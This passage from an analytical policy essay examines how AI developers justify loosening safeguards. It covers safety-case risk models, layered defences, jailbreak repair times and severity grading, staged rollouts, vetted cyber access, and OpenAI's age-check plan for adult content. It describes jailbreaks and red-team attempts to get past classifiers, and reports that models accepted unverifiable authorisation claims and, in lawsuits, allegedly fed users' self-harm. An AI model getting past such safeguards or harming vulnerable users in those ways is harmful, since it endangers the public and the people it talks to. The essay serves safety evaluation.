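Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Measuring both is sensible, but a combined score can stay level when a model answers more harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anyone judging a relaxation would need to see the component scores separately.

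How much outside testing a company needs should depend on the domain. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for a mix of company, third-party and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It argues that governments' expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for the most advanced models. By that standard, a company could rely mostly on its own tests when it changes a rule about pictures of politicians, but it should ask government specialists to try to get past a loosened pathogen classifier.

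### From test results to a risk estimate

Even a very good test result doesn't settle how much risk is left. For example, knowing that attackers need 50 hours to get past a safeguard doesn't tell a company whether they would give up first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could answer that question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm.

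The developer first defines the attacker. In the example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered, and a paid red team tries to get the answers. The team must be at least as capable and well equipped as the novices. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

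Account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The next step turns time into risk. Clymer and colleagues express the yearly harm as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

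Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage if one succeeds. An attacker who invests time t succeeds with probability p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for one without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

Safeguards affect this estimate by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker could fulfil Q requests a day on an unprotected model, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r). The attacker then reaches the same chance of success later:

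p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In this model a safeguard works because many people give up before they get what they need.

Finally, the developer compares the added risk with a threshold set in advance and releases the model only if the risk is lower. The red team keeps attacking after launch. If the risk estimate is heading towards the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline was short enough.

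### The same case without account bans

A company that wants to remove a safeguard can rerun the calculation without it. In an example with invented numbers, there is one attempt a year, and an attacker who gets all the necessary help has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. An unprotected model could provide that help in 30 days. Refusals and classifiers add 90 days, and bans add 60. Without the model, the project would take 276 days. Attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days, and the company's threshold is 10 added deaths a year.

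| Scenario | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 276 | 1.0% | 1.0 | |
| Model with all safeguards | 180 | 5.0% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Model without account bans | 120 | 13.5% | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Model with no safeguards | 30 | 60.7% | 60.7 | 59.7 |

Removing the bans shortens the project by a third but roughly triples the added risk, pushing it over the threshold. This is because many attackers who would have quit before day 180 are still trying on day 120.

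Only the evasion time, E(r), changed in this table. In practice the number of attempts might rise too, because people who feared a ban would now have less to lose. Clymer and colleagues assume this number is fixed, so the company would have to adjust it by hand. It would also need to repeat the red-team exercise, because the original testers worked cautiously to avoid ban penalties and could try cruder, faster attacks without them.

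Removing the classifier that checks the model's answers would change more of the inputs, because other safeguards depend on it.

| Input | Without account bans | Without the output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get past the filters | Shorter if testers can be less careful | Much shorter |
| Time lost to bans | None | Less, because the system logs fewer suspicious requests |
| Speed of fixing jailbreaks | Little change | Slower, because the classifier no longer identifies them |
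| Number of attempts | May rise | May rise |
| Damage if an attempt succeeds | No change | No change |

The method's main weakness is that many of its inputs are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too many cautious assumptions could lead companies to raise false alarms. The method is still useful when a company proposes relaxing a safeguard, because the company has to state which number it expects to change and by how much.

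The argument works best when an attacker needs prolonged help, as with biological weapons. The authors say it is hard to justify where a few requests could do serious damage. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit may be enough, and there are so many routes to harm that it is hard to write a representative set of requests. Even in biology, a case about novices doesn't cover well-resourced attackers, who were part of the reason for Anthropic's broad block on Fable 5.

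### When layers fail together

Companies often defend relaxing a safeguard by pointing to the layers that remain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach as defence in depth, and Anthropic uses the same phrase. Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss.

If two layers each stop 90% of harmful requests and fail independently, 10% of those requests get past the first layer and 10% of the remainder get past the second, so the pair stops 99%. But if the requests that get past the first layer are also harder for the second to catch, the second might stop only half of them, and the pair would stop 95%. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and the pair stops 90%.

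If two layers each stop 90% of harmful requests and together stop 99%, removing one lets through ten times as many. A company that claims the 99% figure therefore can't also claim that it could safely do without one of the layers. If removing a layer really made no difference, the two together never stopped more than 90%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the defences fail independently. In the safety case, the classifiers log the incidents that lead to bans, so a jailbreak that evades the classifiers also lets the attacker avoid a ban. Layers trained on similar examples may miss the same attacks, and attackers look for prompts that get past every layer at once.

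The arrangement of the layers also affects how much they catch. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage examines only what the first one flags, so it can't catch anything the first one misses. If each stage caught 90% of the harmful requests it examined, and a request were blocked only when both flagged it, the pair would block 81%. The second stage is mainly meant to prevent wrongful blocks.

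A company can measure how much its layers overlap by running every harmful test request through all of them, even after one has stopped it, and counting the requests that only the layer it wants to remove would have caught. A list of layers can't replace this count. For example, Anthropic's 2025 list for weapons risks included offline monitoring, but by February 2026 the company had given it less emphasis because it hadn't found the monitoring actionable enough.

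### How long a jailbreak stays open

Each of these defences will sometimes fail, so a company also needs to know how quickly it can repair them. In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. It thought this was acceptable partly because a weapons project needs weeks or months of help, and partly because most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

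Anthropic's confidence in quick repairs came largely from one experiment. Researchers took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, had language models write variations on the first half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though putting it into products could take days. The repair also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

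Anthropic reviewed the estimate in February 2026. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the previous May, which was better than it had predicted. It had also found none for sale in private spaces online, but acknowledged that its investigators might have failed to get into the spaces where they were sold. The universal jailbreaks it learned about privately, through the bounty and outside testers, took longer to fix than it had hoped.

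Slow repairs could undermine the original estimate. If a universal jailbreak became public every 50 days and Anthropic fixed each one in 5 days, attackers would have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If each repair took 25 days, that would rise to 50%. A company that wants to loosen a classifier because it can patch problems quickly should therefore publish its actual repair times. However, Anthropic found that many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a single repair may block several at once.

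### Grading a jailbreak

Repair times matter more for some jailbreaks than for others, and companies have had no agreed way to rank them. The dispute over the Amazon bypass in June 2026 showed how damaging that could be. At the end of the month, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the bypass was still contested.

Anthropic proposed four criteria when it announced the model's return, and then developed them into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on:

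- Capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to use it.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the level given by the total, for instance when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

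Before narrowing a safety margin, a company could test its known jailbreaks against the proposed setting and rescore them on the scale to see whether any rise to a higher level.

Scores can also fall when the safeguard hasn't improved. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. As with uplift scores, the baseline has changed, so a company that wants to show its defences have improved should keep the original scores too.

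*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal follows the style of CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Shared criteria should make disputes like the one in June easier to resolve, but companies and governments could still disagree about the score. A developer that wants to keep selling its model or loosen a safeguard benefits from a low score, so someone outside the company should check any score used to support a relaxation.

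## Relaxing in stages

Tests before a change can't show how millions of people will respond to it, so a company may prefer to loosen a safeguard a little at a time. Any mistake then does less damage, and the company can learn from one step before it takes the next. What it learns depends on how it limits each step. If only trustworthy people get a capability, for instance, the company learns how useful it is but very little about how attackers would use it.

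### Ways to go slowly

The most cautious method is to run the new classifier alongside the old one. Both score the same live traffic, but only the old one blocks requests, and staff read the requests that the two classify differently.

Suppose the old classifier blocks 5,000 requests in a million and the new one would block 1,500 of those and no others, so the change would let through 3,500. Staff read 300 of the 3,500 at random and find nothing harmful. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 3,500, or 35 requests, are harmful. But in the earlier example only 10 requests in a million were harmful, so the new classifier could still be letting through all 10. If only one of the 3,500 were harmful, staff would have to read 3,325 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

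A silent run is therefore good for measuring how much legitimate work a change would free, but poor for measuring misses. It also can't show what people would do next, because the old classifier still stops the conversation before they can ask follow-up questions, and attackers have no reason to change their tactics.

A company can learn more about how users behave by applying the new classifier to a share of traffic, such as 5% of accounts chosen at random. It can then compare how many tasks people finish and how often they complain. This limits harm from casual misuse, but a determined attacker who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting at least one with the looser setting. The company could prevent much of this by choosing verified organisations instead of accounts. The trial may also include very few attackers. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, a trial of 50,000 requests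 would contain an average of 0.5 harmful requests.

Another option is to allow one subtask and keep blocking the rest of the domain. This tests whether the classifier can tell the permitted task apart from related ones, which it didn't have to do while it blocked them all. The test doesn't show that the related tasks are safe to allow, and people may use the permitted task as a step towards a forbidden one.

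The remaining methods don't change the rule for the general public. A company can release only certain outputs, such as finished software patches, or it can exempt vetted users. Anthropic did both in cybersecurity in 2026, and it also allowed one subtask for all users.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards in 2026

| Date | Change | What the public still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Claude Mythos Preview | Use the model at all |
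| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release with a wide safety margin | Most security work, including much that was harmless |
| 24 July | Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone | Search compiled binaries, test systems by attacking them, write exploits |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 gets the same permission, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code | The same |
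| 6 October | Vetted users can apply for three levels of access | The same |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace the previous versions | Anthropic's product page mentions no new public permission |

The April stage gave defenders time more than it produced evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other people had models that could find them. Delay alone can therefore make a later release somewhat safer. This argument is much weaker in biology, because nobody can protect a population against an unknown pathogen in two months.

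Anthropic also planned to try its new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This was sensible, because a new classifier's mistakes do less harm when the model behind it is weaker. But attackers have less reason to work hard at getting past a weaker model's safeguards, so a few weeks without incident would be weak evidence that the same safeguards would work on a stronger model.

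In early June, when Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards needed for a wider release. About a week later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, which helps reconcile the release with its earlier statement.

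At launch, Anthropic could cite a bug bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the earlier calculation, this shows only that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards one during brief testing. The wide margin made up for some of this uncertainty, at least against minor jailbreaks.

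### Why finding flaws came first

Fable 5's original rule was hard to enforce because it depended on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw, which nobody can tell from a request. The July rule for Opus 5 depends on whether the user supplies source code or a compiled binary. A classifier can probably recognise that difference much more reliably, though it is a less precise indicator of danger.

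Anthropic's other reason was that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that an attacker needs both, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's tests, run without safeguards, show how both abilities have developed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
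| Open-source targets where it gained full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| Full exploits of Chrome's code engine in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, which made it safer to let Opus 5 search source code for them. A user who got past the classifiers would still have had a weaker tool for exploiting what the search found. Fable 5.1 lacks this protection because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, which writes exploits better than Mythos 5. Only the safeguards prevent a user from moving from the permitted search to the forbidden attack. Anthropic partly acknowledged this by giving Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5.

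Even for Opus 5, the protection may have been weaker than these tests suggest. Anthropic's system card for the model includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version on simulated company networks. That version completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had a way in. The simulations had no human defenders, and the networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. But many real networks have those weaknesses too, and an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated browser exploit to take advantage of them.

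### The tests behind the July and September changes

When a company allows one subtask, it most needs to know whether the classifier still blocks related ones. Anthropic tested this on samples of real traffic about finding vulnerabilities, which a language model had sorted into searches of source code and of binaries. Opus 5 blocked far fewer source-code searches than Fable 5 and only slightly fewer binary searches. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5. This is good evidence that the classifiers can follow the new rule, but not that the rule permits the right searches, because the test counts every permitted source-code search as a success, no matter who requested it.

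Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to use each model for tasks such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could call the model up to 400 times and could go back and retry after a block. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the new model resisted about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had dropped two tasks from the test and added seven since the previous release, but it reran the older models on the new version, so the comparison is fair.

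Outside testers looked for weaknesses too. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from the model alone. By the same calculation as before, 74 hours without success rules out only an average time to success below about 25 hours. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

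Trajectory Labs' results also show how hard it is to relax safeguards for one subtask in isolation. The firm reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic concluded that in all of them Fable 5.1 had given only the kinds of help its policy allows. But four of those sessions ended with a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but the company could have checked by giving the same testers the same amount of time with the weaker model alone. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the permitted answers contributed.

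Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less purely defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Kelly argued in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on a software vendor's blog, that businesses now need their own controls to replace the screening Anthropic had given up. Such controls may protect a business from mistakes by its own coding agents, but attackers have no reason to install them.

The September change came only 39 days after the July one. The cyber section of the Fable 5.1 system card covers block rates, capabilities and attack tests, but it gives no figures on how people misused the source-code permission on Opus 5 during that time. On that published evidence, the September decision was based on the same sort of tests as the July decision, rather than on the results of the July change. A longer wait might not have helped much, since companies can take months to discover a quiet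 intrusion and may never learn which model the intruder used.

By November the same permission covered a stronger model. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, according to Anthropic. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model one class down, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September. If a company leaves a rule unchanged while the model improves, the rule allows more than it did when the company tested it. The company should therefore treat each new model as a further relaxation of every permission that carries over to it, and repeat the tests that justified those permissions.

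### Giving defenders the patch instead of the model

In August, Anthropic extended the benefits of Mythos 5 to more people without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when users have direct access and can steer the model towards something harmful. Users who receive only a patch or a security alert have much less opportunity to do so.

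Claude Security, a product for business customers, works this way. A user selects code for Mythos 5 to scan in the background. The user then gets a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their own tools on the same principle. A customer using one of these tools might receive suggested patches but couldn't ask the model for an exploit.

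This can be a much safer way to release a capability, but a precise description of an unpatched flaw is still valuable to anyone who wants to attack the software. Anthropic notes in its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards that attackers can sometimes build exploits from a public vulnerability report or a patch. The method therefore depends on users scanning only their own code. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish because so much software contains open-source components that anyone can copy.

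The company learns how many real flaws the model finds and whether its patches work. It doesn't learn what people would ask for if they could prompt the model freely, so a good record here can't justify direct access. The method also won't meet all the needs of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

Anthropic applies the same distinction to companies that want to sell services based on its less restricted models. In October it accepted applications only for services in which a firm's own staff run the model and customers receive finished work. By December it also accepted applications for defensive products that customers use themselves, provided the customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model weren't yet eligible.

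Providing outputs through a narrower interface suits cybersecurity because the useful output, a patch, differs from the harmful one, an exploit. In much of biology, the useful and harmful outputs are more alike. A researcher designing a drug needs the molecule itself, and if that molecule could do harm, a narrower interface doesn't make it safer.

### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser safeguards to vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with Opus models. It had few members at first, and AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, could name only three companies by late May. The programme still had a single level of access in July. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* states that approval removed blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but never on work with little defensive purpose, such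 as writing ransomware.

In October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and split the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers as of early December.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
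| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants face stricter checks for riskier access. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. This design is reasonable, but an attestation is only the applicant's word, so a careless firm could give one too.

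The limits on users matter because the risk grows with the number of people exempted. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed exemptions from its biological safeguards, one of which covered up to 10,000 people at a single life sciences company. It later moved to exemptions for individuals. Suppose each exempted person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it. The chance of at least one incident is then about 10% a year among 10,000 people and 0.025% among 25. An AI developer that vets an employer and then exempts its whole workforce has also checked very few of the people who can use the model.

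Biology has a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work doesn't loosen any biology safeguards, so someone approved to test a power grid gets no extra help with virology. Anthropic had planned to admit a small number of researchers and keep the cyber safeguards in place for them. This stage moved slowly. When Anthropic announced free accounts for scientists, it wrote that it had only just enrolled the first participants in its scheme for Mythos-class models. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

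OpenAI's scheme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for such work, to verified defenders. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that unrestricted access was open only to vetted researchers and to partners in government and business. OpenAI has also offered vetted life science and biodefence institutions a less restricted model, which still blocks help with weapons.

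SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* contrasts the two companies' early approaches. OpenAI relied on identity checks, monitoring and policy enforcement, while Anthropic withheld its model from all but named partners. The review questions whether identity checks and trusted-user programmes are enough to widen access safely. An identity check shows who someone is and makes it easier to hold them responsible afterwards, but it can't show what they intend to do or whether someone else will steal their password. With its October tiers, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach for ordinary defenders but kept individual review for the most dangerous work.

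Both schemes also give the AI companies power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the initial release as limited to a few major technology companies. Starting with them was defensible because they maintain software that billions of people use, but a small hospital supplier also has flaws to fix and is much less able to lobby.

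### Why vetted users say little about attackers

If vetted users cause no harm for some months, that is weak evidence that a company can safely offer the capability to everyone, because the company chose those users for being unlikely to cause harm.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would use a capability for an attack, and vetting keeps out 99% of such people. About one vetted user in 100,000 is then an attacker, and a programme with 1,000 vetted users has roughly a 99% chance of containing none. Its record will almost certainly be clean whether the capability is harmless or devastating in the wrong hands, so a clean record should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. If the company then opened the capability to a million unvetted people, about 1,000 of them would be attackers.

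A company can learn from vetted users how much legitimate work the capability makes possible, and it can use their requests as realistic examples of harmless work to train a more precise classifier. It may also learn how powerful the model is, because if defenders keep finding critical flaws with it, attackers probably would too.

A company can combine vetted access with a silent run. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic relied on classifiers for monitoring and restricted access to vetted partners. Nearly everything a classifier flags among such users is legitimate work, so the company gets a good measure of false positives. It learns almost nothing about how often the classifier misses misuse, because these users rarely misuse the model.

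Even the measure of legitimate demand leaves out everyone who decided applying wasn't worth the trouble. To learn about attackers, the company has to go back to expert red teams and bounties, or look for misuse after a public release.

The model's own judgement can't replace vetting, because a penetration tester and a criminal can both claim to have the owner's permission. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

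### Complaints about identity checks, delay and data retention

In *Fuck your AI safeguards*, Õunapuu doubted that Anthropic would keep his identity documents from leaking. Individuals applying to Anthropic's programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that a partner company, Persona, handles the verification and that Anthropic has promised not to train models on the identity data. That promise does not address the risk of a leak. The best way to address it would be to keep the documents only briefly, or to accept other proof from people with a long public record in security.

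Delay has become a larger problem for some applicants and a smaller one for others. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer everyone within two business days. In October, when it introduced the new tiers, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave a target of seven. By December the target for Defense Access had fallen to two days, but penetration testers were waiting more than two weeks. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while Anthropic reviews the rest of their request, which helps a team that needs to analyse an attack in progress but not a testing firm whose contract is about to start.

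Anthropic has also said that it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Others may be turned down for reasons they can't change. The company considers whether someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are sensible, but they mean that an honest defender may be refused because of where it operates.

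The objection to data retention concerns more people, because retention also affects customers who never apply for an exemption. Since Fable 5, Anthropic has required businesses to let it keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default. It says it needs the data to detect attacks that spread across many requests and to find and reduce false positives. It has promised not to use the data for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety, to log every time a person looks at the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

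Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that government visibility was now a related concern, because the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. The connection is loose, since sharing a model doesn't involve sharing customers' conversations. The worry is still fair, because keeping conversations makes it possible to hand them over, and a penetration tester's conversations may describe a client's unpatched flaws in detail.

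Õunapuu's complaint about losing exemptions from data retention didn't apply to every customer, because organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos models could keep it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would run. If that works as described, it would resolve much of the complaint for large businesses, but probably not for freelancers.

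Most of these burdens are easier to justify for someone who wants to write exploits than for someone who wants to fix a bug. Anthropic says that ordinary secure development shouldn't need the Cyber Verification Program, and its rules classify fixing simple flaws as benign. By that standard, the block on Õunapuu's one-line fix was a false positive, and the right remedy was a better classifier. A company that tells wrongly blocked users to apply for an exemption makes them submit documents and spend time because of its mistake. It also loses evidence of its public safeguard's errors, because users who are exempt or have left no longer show up among those wrongly blocked.

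## Replacing a ban with an age check

When a company vets security professionals, it keeps the safeguard for the public and exempts a few people. A company can also drop a safeguard for most of its users because it expects a different one to prevent the same harms. It then needs evidence that the replacement covers everything the old safeguard did. OpenAI faced this problem when it planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT and to rely on age checks to keep children out.

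### What the ban was for

*Moral hazard*, a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, describes how OpenAI came to ban erotic uses of its models. Its author, Steven Adler, led the company's product safety team in 2021, when a customer was running a text-based role-playing game on the models. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI introduced the sexual content itself. OpenAI imposed the ban after months of debate. According to Adler, staff worried about users' intense attachments to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, and they lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. He writes that erotica itself wasn't the problem.

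The ban therefore kept sexual content from minors, limited emotional dependence, and kept the model away from scenes of abuse. An age check does only the first of these, and an adult in a mental health crisis will pass it.

OpenAI had been reconsidering the ban since at least May 2024, when it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. Joanne Jang told NPR that the company wanted people to have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but that deepfakes were out of the question (Michigan Public, 2024). Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that OpenAI changed its guidelines in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts.

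### Three claims in one announcement

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a much broader change on X. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had since mitigated the serious issues and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), the relaxation would eventually include erotica for verified adults.

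Altman's argument depended on three claims: that OpenAI's mental health fixes worked, that the company could keep minors out, and that erotic conversations wouldn't harm adults. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model that responds well to a suicidal user may still fail to detect that the user is 14, and a perfect age check wouldn't show whether a lonely adult is better or worse off after six months with an erotic chatbot.

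### Whether the mental health fixes worked

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, 13 days after Altman's post. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated version of ChatGPT's default model with earlier ones. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work.

| Type of conversation | Fall in substandard answers in live traffic | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Pass rate on hard automated tests, before and after |
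|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The automated tests probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. The tests also used language models as graders. The clinicians found smaller gains, though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. They often disagreed about what counted as a good answer, agreeing with one another on 71% to 77% of responses.

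The live-traffic figures are more relevant, but a 65% fall still leaves 35 substandard answers for every 100 there were before. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15%, partly overlapping, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A news report carried by LexisNexis in January 2026 put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so each group would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change substantially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

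This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT gave better answers to people in distress. It doesn't show that fewer of them came to harm, which would require following users over time. Adler complained that OpenAI had shared how common suicidal thoughts and psychosis were among its users without comparing the figures to earlier ones. He suggested regular public reports, perhaps quarterly. The published results also include no tests of long erotic conversations with adults, where the ban had been limiting attachment.

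A fix can also weaken when the product changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran the same tests on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult. But when the institute's clinical reviewers judged that a prompt called for crisis help, the share of replies that mentioned a hotline fell from 33% to 23% (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). OpenAI would therefore have to repeat its October 2025 tests on whichever model it used for erotica.

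Lawsuits are another possible sign that the fixes fell short, though their claims are so far only allegations. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that a user became deeply attached to ChatGPT and that it had become a "suicide coach" by late 2025. If that is right, the October update may already have been in place. PolitiFact reports that in an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT.

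By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler. Even if the plaintiffs win, their cases won't show how often ChatGPT fails, but they may lead to the release of internal test results that would.

### How many minors would get through

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage restrictions, which limit sexual roleplay, among other things. Adults restricted by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to the verification company Persona. OpenAI published no error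 rate.

The Wall Street Journal later reported one. At one point the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. On those figures:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors classed as adults

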